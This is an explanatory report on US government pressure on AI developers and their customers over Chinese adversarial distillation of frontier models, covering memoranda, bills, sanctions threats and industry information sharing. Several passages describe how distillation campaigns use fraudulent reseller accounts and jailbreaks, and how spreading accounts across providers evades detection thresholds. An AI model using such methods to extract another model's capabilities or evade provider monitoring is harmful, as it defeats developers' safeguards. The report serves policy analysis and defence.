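# State pressure on AI developers to coordinate against rival projects

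## What does it mean for a government to enlist AI companies against a rival?

Governments that treat artificial intelligence as a contest between states have begun to ask their own AI companies to act together against a competitor. The most visible case is in the United States, where the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026 accusing entities based mainly in China of copying the abilities of American AI models on an industrial scale. The office promised to promote wider information sharing among American developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The American companies in the dispute are mostly frontier developers, which train models at or near the best capability of the day, namely Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). The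 Chinese companies named repeatedly are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

In this report, a rival project is an AI developer or programme that a government wants to hold back. Coordinated pressure is joint action by several companies that denies a rival project access, supplies, customers or standing. State enlistment is a government's attempt to get companies to take part in coordinated pressure, whether the government uses a request, reward, threat or order. The attempt counts as enlistment even if the companies refuse.

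### Distillation, open weights and export controls

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger "teacher" model and uses the answers as training data for a weaker "student". Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) recounts that Google researchers described the original form in 2015, for image and speech recognition. Toner, who heads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security and once sat on OpenAI's board, stresses that the technique is ordinary. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. Academics also distil commercial models, and few people object as long as the academics are not building a competing product.

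The dispute is over adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model, against that company's terms of service and usually through disguised accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to query Claude, and by Anthropic's own count there were more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, a volume that would hardly stand out for a business customer.

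Distillation can let the student's developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but it doesn't provide a copy of the teacher model. Stealing the whole model would require taking the file of weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. Toner puts that file at several terabytes for a leading model. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation.

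Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service, so the owner can watch for misuse and shut accounts. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Closing the weights does not protect a model against distillation, which needs only the model's answers, but it does determine what pressure is possible. An American developer can refuse to serve a Chinese one. Moonshot's open-weight models are available to anyone, so the only American option against them is for American companies not to use them. Some American companies have used them. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had built a product on a Moonshot model, according to an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express.

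Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to certain countries or users. The United States applies them to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also has an Entity List of foreign organisations that American suppliers cannot freely supply. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on that list over distillation. A company that export controls prevent from buying chips may still be able to rent them. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes Chinese use of American chips in Southeast Asian data centres as one of the harder loopholes to close.

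### Why a state would want joint action

A rival that one company blocks can turn to another. By April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation by Chinese firms, so a rival had at least three good models to distill from. Suppose, for illustration, that each company had an 80 percent chance of keeping a given rival out, and that their successes were independent. The chance that all three would succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Roughly half the time, the rival would gain access to at least one model, which may be all it needs.

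A company that acts alone also risks losing customers. Toner points out that tighter defences will wrongly flag some legitimate customers. Those customers may move to competitors that have not tightened their defences, and the rival may do the same. If all the companies tighten at once, they lose fewer customers and are better defended. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the AP that finding unauthorised distillation among ordinary requests is like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought coordination among the laboratories could help, and that the federal government could help bring it about.

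Governments enlist AI companies instead of simply passing a law partly because the companies hold the evidence. The public case against the Chinese laboratories has rested largely on disclosures by the companies that say they were copied. A ban on distillation would also be unenforceable, according to Fedasiuk (2026) in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, because any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. A government trying to stop distillation therefore needs the companies' logs and engineers more than a new ban.

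Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* raises a serious objection to relying on companies, however well they coordinate. It argues that private defences cannot change the incentives of Chinese laboratories, which gain a great deal from copying and face few consequences, and that only the state can impose serious penalties, through sanctions and the Entity List. The article still favours cooperation among the companies, but as a defence to be combined with punishment. Even people who want to stop the copying therefore disagree about whether enlisting companies can do much by itself.

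### Regulation, self-help and safety pacts

Enlistment differs from regulation that binds each company separately. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rival may lose just as much under such a rule as under a joint refusal by suppliers. But each supplier can comply without coordinating with its competitors or knowing what they are doing, and it would have the same duty if it were the only supplier in the market.

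The other related case is cooperation that companies begin themselves, and the American example is hard to classify because the companies acted first. In February, Anthropic wrote that "No company can solve this alone" and called for a joint response from the industry, cloud providers and policymakers, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. It was already passing technical indicators to other laboratories. By the time of the April memorandum, American companies were sharing information with each other about distillation attempts, according to Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft*. Some of that work ran through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

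In April the White House was largely responding to a complaint that the companies had brought to it. Government enlistment explains little of what companies would have done without official encouragement, but it does explain any effort they widen or continue because the government wants them to. This distinction can seem unimportant from abroad. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the whole affair as coordinated action across the US government and industry.

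Governments also bring AI companies together for purposes unrelated to any rival. On 3 December 2026 American officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss a voluntary accord on safety controls. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord falls outside the definition of enlistment because it applies to the signatories' own models, although it involves several companies, one government and no compulsion, as enlistment often does.

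### The levers and who holds them

Companies can press a rival in six main ways, and no single kind of company controls them all.

| What companies do | Who holds the lever | What the rival can try instead |
|---|---|---|
| Share evidence of copying | Model developers, and cloud providers that carry their models | New accounts that match no known pattern |
| Refuse service | Model developers and cloud providers | Access through intermediaries |
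| Delay or narrow a release | Model developers | Copying the previous model, or waiting |
| Withhold chips or computing power | Chipmakers for sales, cloud providers for rentals | Renting in another country, or home-made chips |
| Decline to buy or host the rival's models | Business customers and cloud providers | Selling elsewhere, or giving the weights away |
| Name the rival publicly | Any company with evidence, usually a model developer | Denial |

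Evidence here means fairly narrow security information. Just Security's examples are the signatures of fraudulent account networks and the changing techniques of the people behind them. One developer might notice a cluster of accounts with the same odd habits and warn another to look for it. Sharing this information helps even if only two developers take part. Refusing to provide services or chips requires far broader cooperation, because a single willing seller can undo the refusal.

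Delaying or narrowing a release is the bluntest of the six for a model developer, because the developer withholds its product from paying customers to keep it from a rival. The restriction also has to hold at every point of access, since the rival can regain access if even one approved customer resells its own.

If a chipmaker such as Nvidia declines to ship processors to China, Chinese developers can still rent its chips in a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre. Only the cloud provider that runs the data centre can refuse them, so a government that wants to cut off both sales and rentals has to enlist cloud providers as well as chipmakers.

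A very large number of businesses could each decline a rival's models, but most have no part in the dispute and want a cheap model that works. It would be hard to organise them to act together. The state can act as a customer itself, however, and CTB with Zhou Zhou counts procurement bans among the main American measures against Chinese models.

A single company can accuse a rival by name, as Anthropic did in February, but an accusation carries more weight when several companies make it. Congress has considered having the government do the naming instead. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April 2026 would create a public list of those responsible for extracting American models and authorise sanctions against them.

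### Request, reward, threat and order

A government can pressure a company through a request, a reward, a threat or an order, and news reports tend not to distinguish between them. A company is free to decline a request. A reward gives it something for agreeing, a threat attaches a harm to refusal, and an order is legally binding. The recent American examples below illustrate only these degrees of pressure. Each was directed at a company's own conduct or business, and none called for joint action against a rival.

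Even a request, the mildest degree of pressure, can be disputed by the people involved, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration asked the company to gate the release, meaning to restrict who could use the model, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July. Two unnamed people cited in the report said the administration had begun to dictate which companies could have the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

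Government contracts are the obvious reward for companies that cooperate. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an instruction in a June national security memorandum to adopt the most advanced models quickly, from several vendors. The White House presented this as a way to strengthen national security, not as payment for action against China. A government can also grant permission to export. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to Chinese buyers if the US government received a 25 percent fee, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian-language report *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. That permission sent chips towards the rival, but a government could attach different conditions to the next one.

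Many of the loudest threats are aimed at someone other than the companies a government wants to enlist. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sanctions on 21 July 2026, he was threatening Chinese laboratories. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did threaten an American company in November. He and two other committee chairmen had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a closed-door briefing during a controversy over the company's links with a customer in Singapore. Mast said he would subpoena Huang if Huang did not respond, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Huang resigned on 12 November, before the date of the briefing, and Nvidia had reinstated him by 23 November, as Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*. Mast threatened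 to compel testimony, which is a weaker measure than compelling a company to cut off a customer.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users had got past the models' safeguards. American users lost access too, because Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the order was meant to keep infrastructure safe.

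The April memorandum on distillation is mild compared with that order. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it is formally addressed to the heads of federal departments and agencies. It promises to help companies work together but doesn't order them to do anything. It belongs at the request end of the scale, if a promise of help counts as a request.

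### Rivals at home

A rival project may also be domestic. In June the Commerce Department held back two models made by Anthropic, an American developer, but it acted on the company directly, and the reported order did not ask other companies to help. A government that wanted to enlist other companies against a domestic developer could use most of the same forms of pressure. It could ask cloud providers to stop hosting the developer's models, chipmakers to put its orders last, or business customers to buy elsewhere.

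Pressure on a foreign rival can also harm domestic companies that nobody meant to hold back. Fedasiuk warns that confining American industry to models that nobody can distil would protect two or three frontier laboratories at the expense of every other developer. A joint refusal to use Chinese open-weight models would force American firms such as Anysphere to find another model to build on, and they might well have to buy it from a larger competitor.

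## What has the US government asked companies to do about Chinese developers?

The US government's complaint about copied models dates to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which came close to matching OpenAI's best model at an apparently far lower cost. American technology shares fell sharply. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither man asked American companies to do anything in response.

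Over the following year, the companies made many of the complaints. Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI wrote to members of the House select committee on China about what it saw as DeepSeek's continuing attempts to distil American models. Bloomberg Government called the White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, issued fifteen months after R1's release, the first major American response to such complaints.

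### The Kratsios memorandum

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the memorandum. LatestLY's *US Flags Industrial-scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* reproduces its central passages, in which he calls the copying deliberate and coordinated. He accuses the foreign entities behind it of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to escape detection and of jailbreaking the models (getting past their safeguards with crafted prompts) to expose proprietary information.

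He complained that the copies could look comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks and cost much less to make, though he did not claim they were as good. He also warned that copying could strip out a model's security protections and the mechanisms meant to keep its answers neutral and truthful. The think tank IAPS points out in *AI Distillation Attacks* that he accepted ordinary distillation as legitimate, including for open-weight models.

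Kratsios named no company in the memorandum. A day later, on 24 April, the State Department reportedly ordered American diplomats, rather than companies, to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security.

The memorandum commits the administration to four lines of action:

1. Share information with American AI companies about attempts at unauthorised, industrial-scale distillation, including the tactics and the actors involved.
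2. Enable the private sector to coordinate better against such attacks.
3. Work with industry on best practices for identifying, mitigating and remedying these campaigns, and on stronger defences.
4. Explore a range of measures to hold the foreign actors accountable.

All four require only the administration to act. A company that ignored the memorandum would have missed, at most, useful intelligence about who was copying its models.

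The promise to help companies coordinate bears most directly on joint action, but it is one short sentence that doesn't describe a method. The word "enable" implies that the companies already want to coordinate but something is stopping them. According to Just Security, the obstacle is antitrust law, and companies were sharing little about distillation in April because they were unsure what competitors may lawfully tell each other. Kratsios's office can't settle that question because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce the antitrust laws, so his promise depends on what those agencies do.

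The promise of accountability is even weaker, because the administration said only that it would "explore" measures. IAPS complains that the memorandum gives no detail on which legal powers the government would use or how it would enforce them. It also leaves out the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The timing may explain some of this vagueness. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* notes that the memorandum came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The White House had reason to avoid committing to specific measures before that meeting.

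In June Trump signed a binding national security memorandum that told agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The orders on distillation are addressed to the military and the intelligence agencies.

### Huizenga's bill

Eight days before the Kratsios memorandum, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that copy American models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) calls the offence a "model extraction attack". A developer commits one if, to build or improve another model, it extracts a closed model's capabilities without authorisation by getting round access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms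 of service that forbid such training.

Any one of those is enough, so a foreign company that opened an account in its own name and paid its bills would still qualify if it trained on the model's answers in breach of its contract. The model's owner writes that contract, so American developers would partly decide who faces US sanctions.

The bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign company that carries out such an attack, not just Chinese ones. A French or Canadian start-up could therefore end up on the public list, but an American start-up could not be listed for doing the same thing.

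Proving why someone queried a model is hard, and the bill lets officials infer the purpose from circumstances. These include the volume and timing of the queries, coordinated use of several accounts, and a match between the queries and another model's development schedule.

Within 180 days of enactment, the government would have to determine which foreign entities had carried out attacks and which had supplied the fraudulent accounts. It would publish the attackers' names and report to Congress within 210 days, with annual updates for three years. The End-User Review Committee, a group of agencies that decides who goes on the Entity List, would vote on adding offenders. The president could also choose to block their property in the United States.

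The Entity List provision seems narrower than the bill's title suggests. In the version Huizenga introduced, the compulsory vote appears to cover only attacks made after the government finishes its first assessment. The campaigns Anthropic reported in February would therefore not force a vote, though the president could still impose sanctions over them. That would give the Chinese laboratories an incentive to stop, which is close to how Just Security interprets the bill as a whole. It argues that the president can offer to withhold optional penalties in return for better conduct, which he could not do if they were automatic.

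The bill places few demands on the American developers. They could voluntarily report attacks to the Commerce Department in confidence, and officials could not publish their confidential information without permission. The bill does not create a way for the companies to tell one another about attacks. IAPS lists the lack of antitrust provisions among the bill's main gaps and recommends that the government study the legal barriers to cooperation.

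If a president imposed the sanctions, American companies would then be legally required to comply, each separately, as they are with export controls. Just Security expects blocking sanctions to affect payments, hosting and licensing, and to raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill by 43 votes to 0 after its session of 22 April, with an amendment that transferred the State Department's tasks to the Commerce Department. In August *H.R. 8283 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a PolicySoup bill tracker, still showed it at the committee stage. Supporters could try to attach it to the annual defence bill, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) does not list it among the four bills whose provisions lawmakers were circulating for that purpose. All four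 concern chips. If Congress does not pass Huizenga's bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and supporters would have to start again in a Congress where Democrats will control both chambers. The unanimous committee vote suggests that they could find Democratic votes.

In April the House China committee was also preparing a report urging the Commerce Department to treat model extraction as industrial espionage and to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The report recommended referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Both the report and Huizenga's draft encouraged setting up an information-sharing centre with government help, similar to the arrangement that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had just begun among themselves.

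Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced a milder bill on 22 October. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. The bill went to the House science committee.

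### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

On 17 July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company said it was the world's largest open-weight system and that its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable. American technology shares fell in a sell-off similar to the one after R1, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*.

Five days later Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of distilling Fable to develop K3. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Bessent, who had spoken of sanctions the day before, posted that he was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist and imposing sanctions.

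In April Kratsios accused unnamed entities and promised to explore measures. By July the government was threatening a named company over a named product. But neither official's post, as reported, asked Anthropic, Nvidia or anyone else to act.

There was little public evidence. Kratsios wrote that "we have information", but the posts, as AsiaOne reports them, contain no account records, query counts or technical comparison of the two models. Anthropic had given figures when it accused Moonshot and the others in February, but this time its public policy executive, Sarah Heck, wrote that Chinese theft of American models "creates serious national security risks for the United States". Her statement supports the government's general concern but does not show what went into K3.

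The timing also limits what Fable could have contributed. Anthropic released Fable only in June, and the Commerce Department's order then kept it offline for more than two weeks. A model of K3's size usually takes months to train, so if Moonshot did distil Fable, it probably did so late in the process, when a developer refines a model that already has most of its final abilities. Such refinement can still matter a good deal, but readers could easily mistake the accusation that K3 was trained partly on Fable's answers for the much larger claim that K3 is a copy of Fable.

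Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House official's claim about chips. Nvidia had an interest in the matter, since evidence that its restricted chips were reaching Chinese developers would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its sales. Still, the government and a company whose help it would need were disputing the facts in public.

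Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and said that China respects intellectual property. Lin Jian of the foreign ministry said that China opposes turning science, technology and trade into political weapons. In the remarks AsiaOne quotes, neither official addressed the servers in Thailand or said how Moonshot had trained K3.

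On 20 November, four months after the threat, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that American officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. Trump had received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Just Security's argument about bargaining could explain the delay, since a president can hold back a sanction and trade it for something else. Alternatively, officials may have lacked evidence they were willing to defend, or feared retaliation. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is correct.

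The government could still blacklist companies. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, according to Lau and colleagues, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had faced allegations of helping China obtain restricted chips. Such a listing can interrupt a chip supplier's later deliveries. It would also make business harder for Moonshot, but it would not affect the copies of Moonshot's models already in use.

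### Pressure on the customers

In 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the China committee, also opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. They wrote to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model in its customer service agent, and to Anysphere, whose Composer 2 model builds on a version of Kimi. They also wrote to DoorDash, whose co-founder had said that the company routes some tasks in an internal system through Kimi.

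Letters like these are requests. Even if a subpoena followed, a company could answer every question and keep using Qwen. The letters do make using the model harder, since the company's lawyers and public relations staff then have to justify a choice that its engineers may have made because the model was cheap and good enough.

Airbnb's later statement to Reuters is an example of such a justification. The company said that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that the Chinese models it uses are open-source and run only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate and protected. This addresses the concern that data might flow to China, but not the China hawks' fear, described in the Reuters report, that American firms will come to depend on Chinese developers. Moolenaar maintains that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their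 own infrastructure.

In October the government ordered DeepSeek's removal from federal civilian systems. This is one of the few actual orders in the record, and it binds government users. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using a model from Alibaba, another Chinese developer, to let people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. The October order covers only DeepSeek, so it is much narrower than what IAPS proposed in the spring, which was that Huizenga's bill should bar federal agencies from using any model made by an entity of concern, with exemptions for national security and research.

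The disclosure plan that Reuters reported in November remained under consideration. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed requiring American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration or would become a formal rule.

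If the government adopted the plan, disclosure would be mandatory, but each company would still decide for itself whether to drop the Chinese model. Many might drop it to avoid embarrassment. This is a clever way to press a large group of customers that would be hard to bring together in an agreement.

Disclosure could also backfire. The three models that processed the most text in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. Disclosure shames a company most when few others have to make the same admission. If hundreds of familiar businesses posted the notice, readers might conclude that using Qwen is normal, and a company that had been nervous about using it might feel safer.

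Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency that broke the story, uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own infrastructure. A rule covering every model derived from a Chinese one would apply to a lot of American engineering work, but companies could easily avoid a rule that covered only unmodified models.

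### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration created new ways to deal with the leading AI companies as a group. At the end of September Trump signed an accord with them that he described as morally binding. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies promised strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep America leading the world in superintelligence.

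That mandate could easily cover a campaign against Chinese developers. Kratsios promised to share intelligence and help the companies coordinate, and a body that exists to keep America ahead, and whose head also oversees the intelligence agencies, would be a natural place to do both. The early December meeting with company representatives would have been an obvious occasion to raise the subject.

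The commitments reported from that meeting concern only the companies' own models. Besides hiring auditors, the companies agreed to set up their internal teams by the end of the year, and the White House said they wanted the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance with the accord. The officials may also have discussed Chinese developers, but the reported results include no request for action against them.

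The accord still matters to the question of joint action because it gives the government a regular meeting with most of the companies it would want to enlist. In April, Kratsios could only promise to help "the private sector" coordinate, but by December officials were meeting with the relevant companies and had agreed on tasks and deadlines with them. Officials could easily add another item to that agenda, and outsiders might not hear of it for some time.

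### An offer to help, so far

On the public record, the US government has mainly offered to make joint action easier. The closest it has come to requesting it is Kratsios's promise to enable coordination the companies had already begun. The government's harsher steps had other targets. Bessent threatened Moonshot, the October order bound federal agencies, and the congressional letters went to individual customers.

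A company may treat an offer from the White House differently from one by a trade association. The same administration had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, and it can steer government contracts towards companies it likes. A developer might reasonably take an offer to help companies coordinate as a sign that the government expects them to do so. Officials could also have made firmer demands in private that published documents and press reports don't show.

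Both points are fair, but they carry little weight here. The developers had their own reasons to want the help, so their cooperation doesn't show that they felt pressured. Evidence of pressure would have to come from a company that was reluctant to share information or cut off a customer but did so after hearing from the government, and the public episodes do not include one.

The case for calling this pressure is stronger for companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash had not complained about the models and were apparently satisfied with them when two committee chairmen wrote to ask about their use and officials began to discuss requiring the companies to disclose it publicly. The government wants these companies to do something they would probably not choose to do, although it has approached them individually and has not yet told any of them to stop using the models.

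## How would companies act together against model copying?

The White House promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against copying, but it did not describe what they would do. Any joint effort has to begin with detection, because a provider must recognise a copying campaign before it can block it or warn others.

### What a provider sees

A single request in a copying campaign looks ordinary. Anthropic published an approximation of one, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Many honest customers probably write similar prompts. The campaign becomes visible only when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all seeking the same narrow ability.

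Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer that wants to copy Claude must first get accounts under another name, typically through a reseller that controls many of them. Some of those accounts may share a payment method or send requests at coordinated times. As the requests accumulate, their content shows what the developer wants. The developer may ask for step-by-step reasoning as well as answers, since the reasoning is better training material. It may also have Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, then use the grades to train its own model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better attempts.

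When a provider closes some of the accounts used for copying, new ones replace them, or the traffic moves to a cloud platform that also offers the model. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with unrelated requests from other customers.

A provider can read the prompts it receives and its model's answers, and can see when the prompts arrive, how many there are, and which network addresses they come from. For accounts it sells directly, it can also check payment and registration details. But it cannot see what a developer does with the answers or what the same developer asks a competitor's model. Requests that pass through cloud providers or aggregators (services that offer many companies' models in one place) can lose the details that identify the sender, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory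 names six Chinese AI firms*.

The content of the prompts also doesn't settle whether someone is copying a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) lists the common methods of adversarial distillation and warns that each also has harmless uses. For example, researchers routinely have one model grade another's work, and a company may generate large amounts of artificial data for a product that competes with nobody.

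Some copying involves no campaign that a provider could detect. Resellers serving Chinese users also carry requests from students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, and some sell the logs of those conversations to model makers, according to Lawfare. A developer that trains on purchased logs need not send any prompts itself. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct copying. The provider might identify the reseller, but the requests come from ordinary people using the model.

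### The disclosures of early 2026

Anthropic's disclosure of 23 February is the most detailed of the three that American developers made that winter. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies. These figures cover only the exchanges Anthropic detected, and they are a poor guide to the exchanges' value, since a few well-chosen exchanges could teach a model more than many routine ones.

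Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, although the evidence differed from case to case:

- **DeepSeek:** Metadata, the technical details attached to each request, led to specific researchers at the company. The accounts also had payment methods in common and sent synchronised traffic.
- **Moonshot:** The metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The campaign used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to recognise as one operation.
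- **MiniMax:** Anthropic relied on metadata and signs from the computer systems involved, then compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. It caught this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. The evidence is stronger in some cases, because other companies had seen the same actors behaving the same way on their own platforms.

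In a February memo to the House China committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using increasingly sophisticated tactics and relying on distillation to build a new version of its chatbot, according to an April Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The report gives no count of accounts or exchanges for OpenAI and no explanation of how the company traced the activity to DeepSeek.

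Press reports give the least detail about Google's disclosure. Lawfare mentions an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, fewer than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek alone. Bloomberg reported that Google had seen more attempts to extract its models' abilities, but did not name any company Google had accused or describe a method of attribution.

The three companies' figures can't be added into a reliable total, because OpenAI's is missing and nobody outside the companies knows whether Google's 100,000 queries came from a developer that Anthropic had also caught.

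### What pooling would add

Providers might want to compare their evidence because a developer could avoid detection by spreading its accounts among them. Suppose three providers each raise an alarm when they find 1,000 linked accounts, and a developer places 800 accounts with each of them. No provider raises an alarm, even though the developer is running 2,400 accounts. If the providers pool their counts, the total is well above the threshold and all three know to investigate.

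In the same example, a developer that knew the thresholds could run 999 accounts with each of the three providers, or 2,997 in total, without raising an alarm. Pooling would limit it to 999 across all three. If a fourth provider stayed outside the pool, the developer could run another 999 accounts there, doubling its total to 1,998. That is still only half of the 3,996 it could run if none of the four shared anything.

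All this assumes that the providers can tell that the three groups of 800 accounts belong to the same campaign, which they can't do from the counts alone. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has suggested that companies share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two providers can compare hashes to see whether they received the same prompt without showing each other what their customers wrote. But with an ordinary hash, changing one word produces a completely different code, and the campaigns against Anthropic used many variations on a prompt. Providers would need a looser way of matching prompts or would have to rely on the other indicators.

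A provider could also catch the campaign on its own by lowering its threshold to 700 accounts, but it would then have to investigate every honest customer with 700 linked accounts too. Pooling has a similar drawback if the threshold stays the same, because a business with 400 accounts at each provider would now have a combined total of 1,200 and raise an alarm.

### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing some information about model copying through the Frontier Model Forum in April. Bloomberg reported that they wanted to detect copying, identify who was responsible and stop unauthorised users from succeeding, but that doubts about antitrust law limited what they shared.

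Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described its work to a House cybersecurity subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Its six members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced models. The agreement covers much more than copying, including risks from biological and other weapons.

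Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on adversarial distillation would be "especially valuable". He also argued for strengthening existing channels before building new ones, whereas Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan had called for a new information-sharing centre, partly to deal with distillation. Meserole runs one of the existing channels and so has an interest in strengthening them, but his argument that companies share more readily with people they already trust is reasonable.

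In testimony that Just Security quotes, he said more bluntly that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He gave antitrust concerns as the reason for both.

Members can cautiously compare what a copying campaign looks like, but by Meserole's account they have not discussed how to respond. Responses might include closing the same accounts, requiring the same proof of identity from new customers, or changing the answers they give to suspected copiers. Each company has to make those decisions alone. The lawyers' caution has the same practical effect whether or not the law forbids such conversations.

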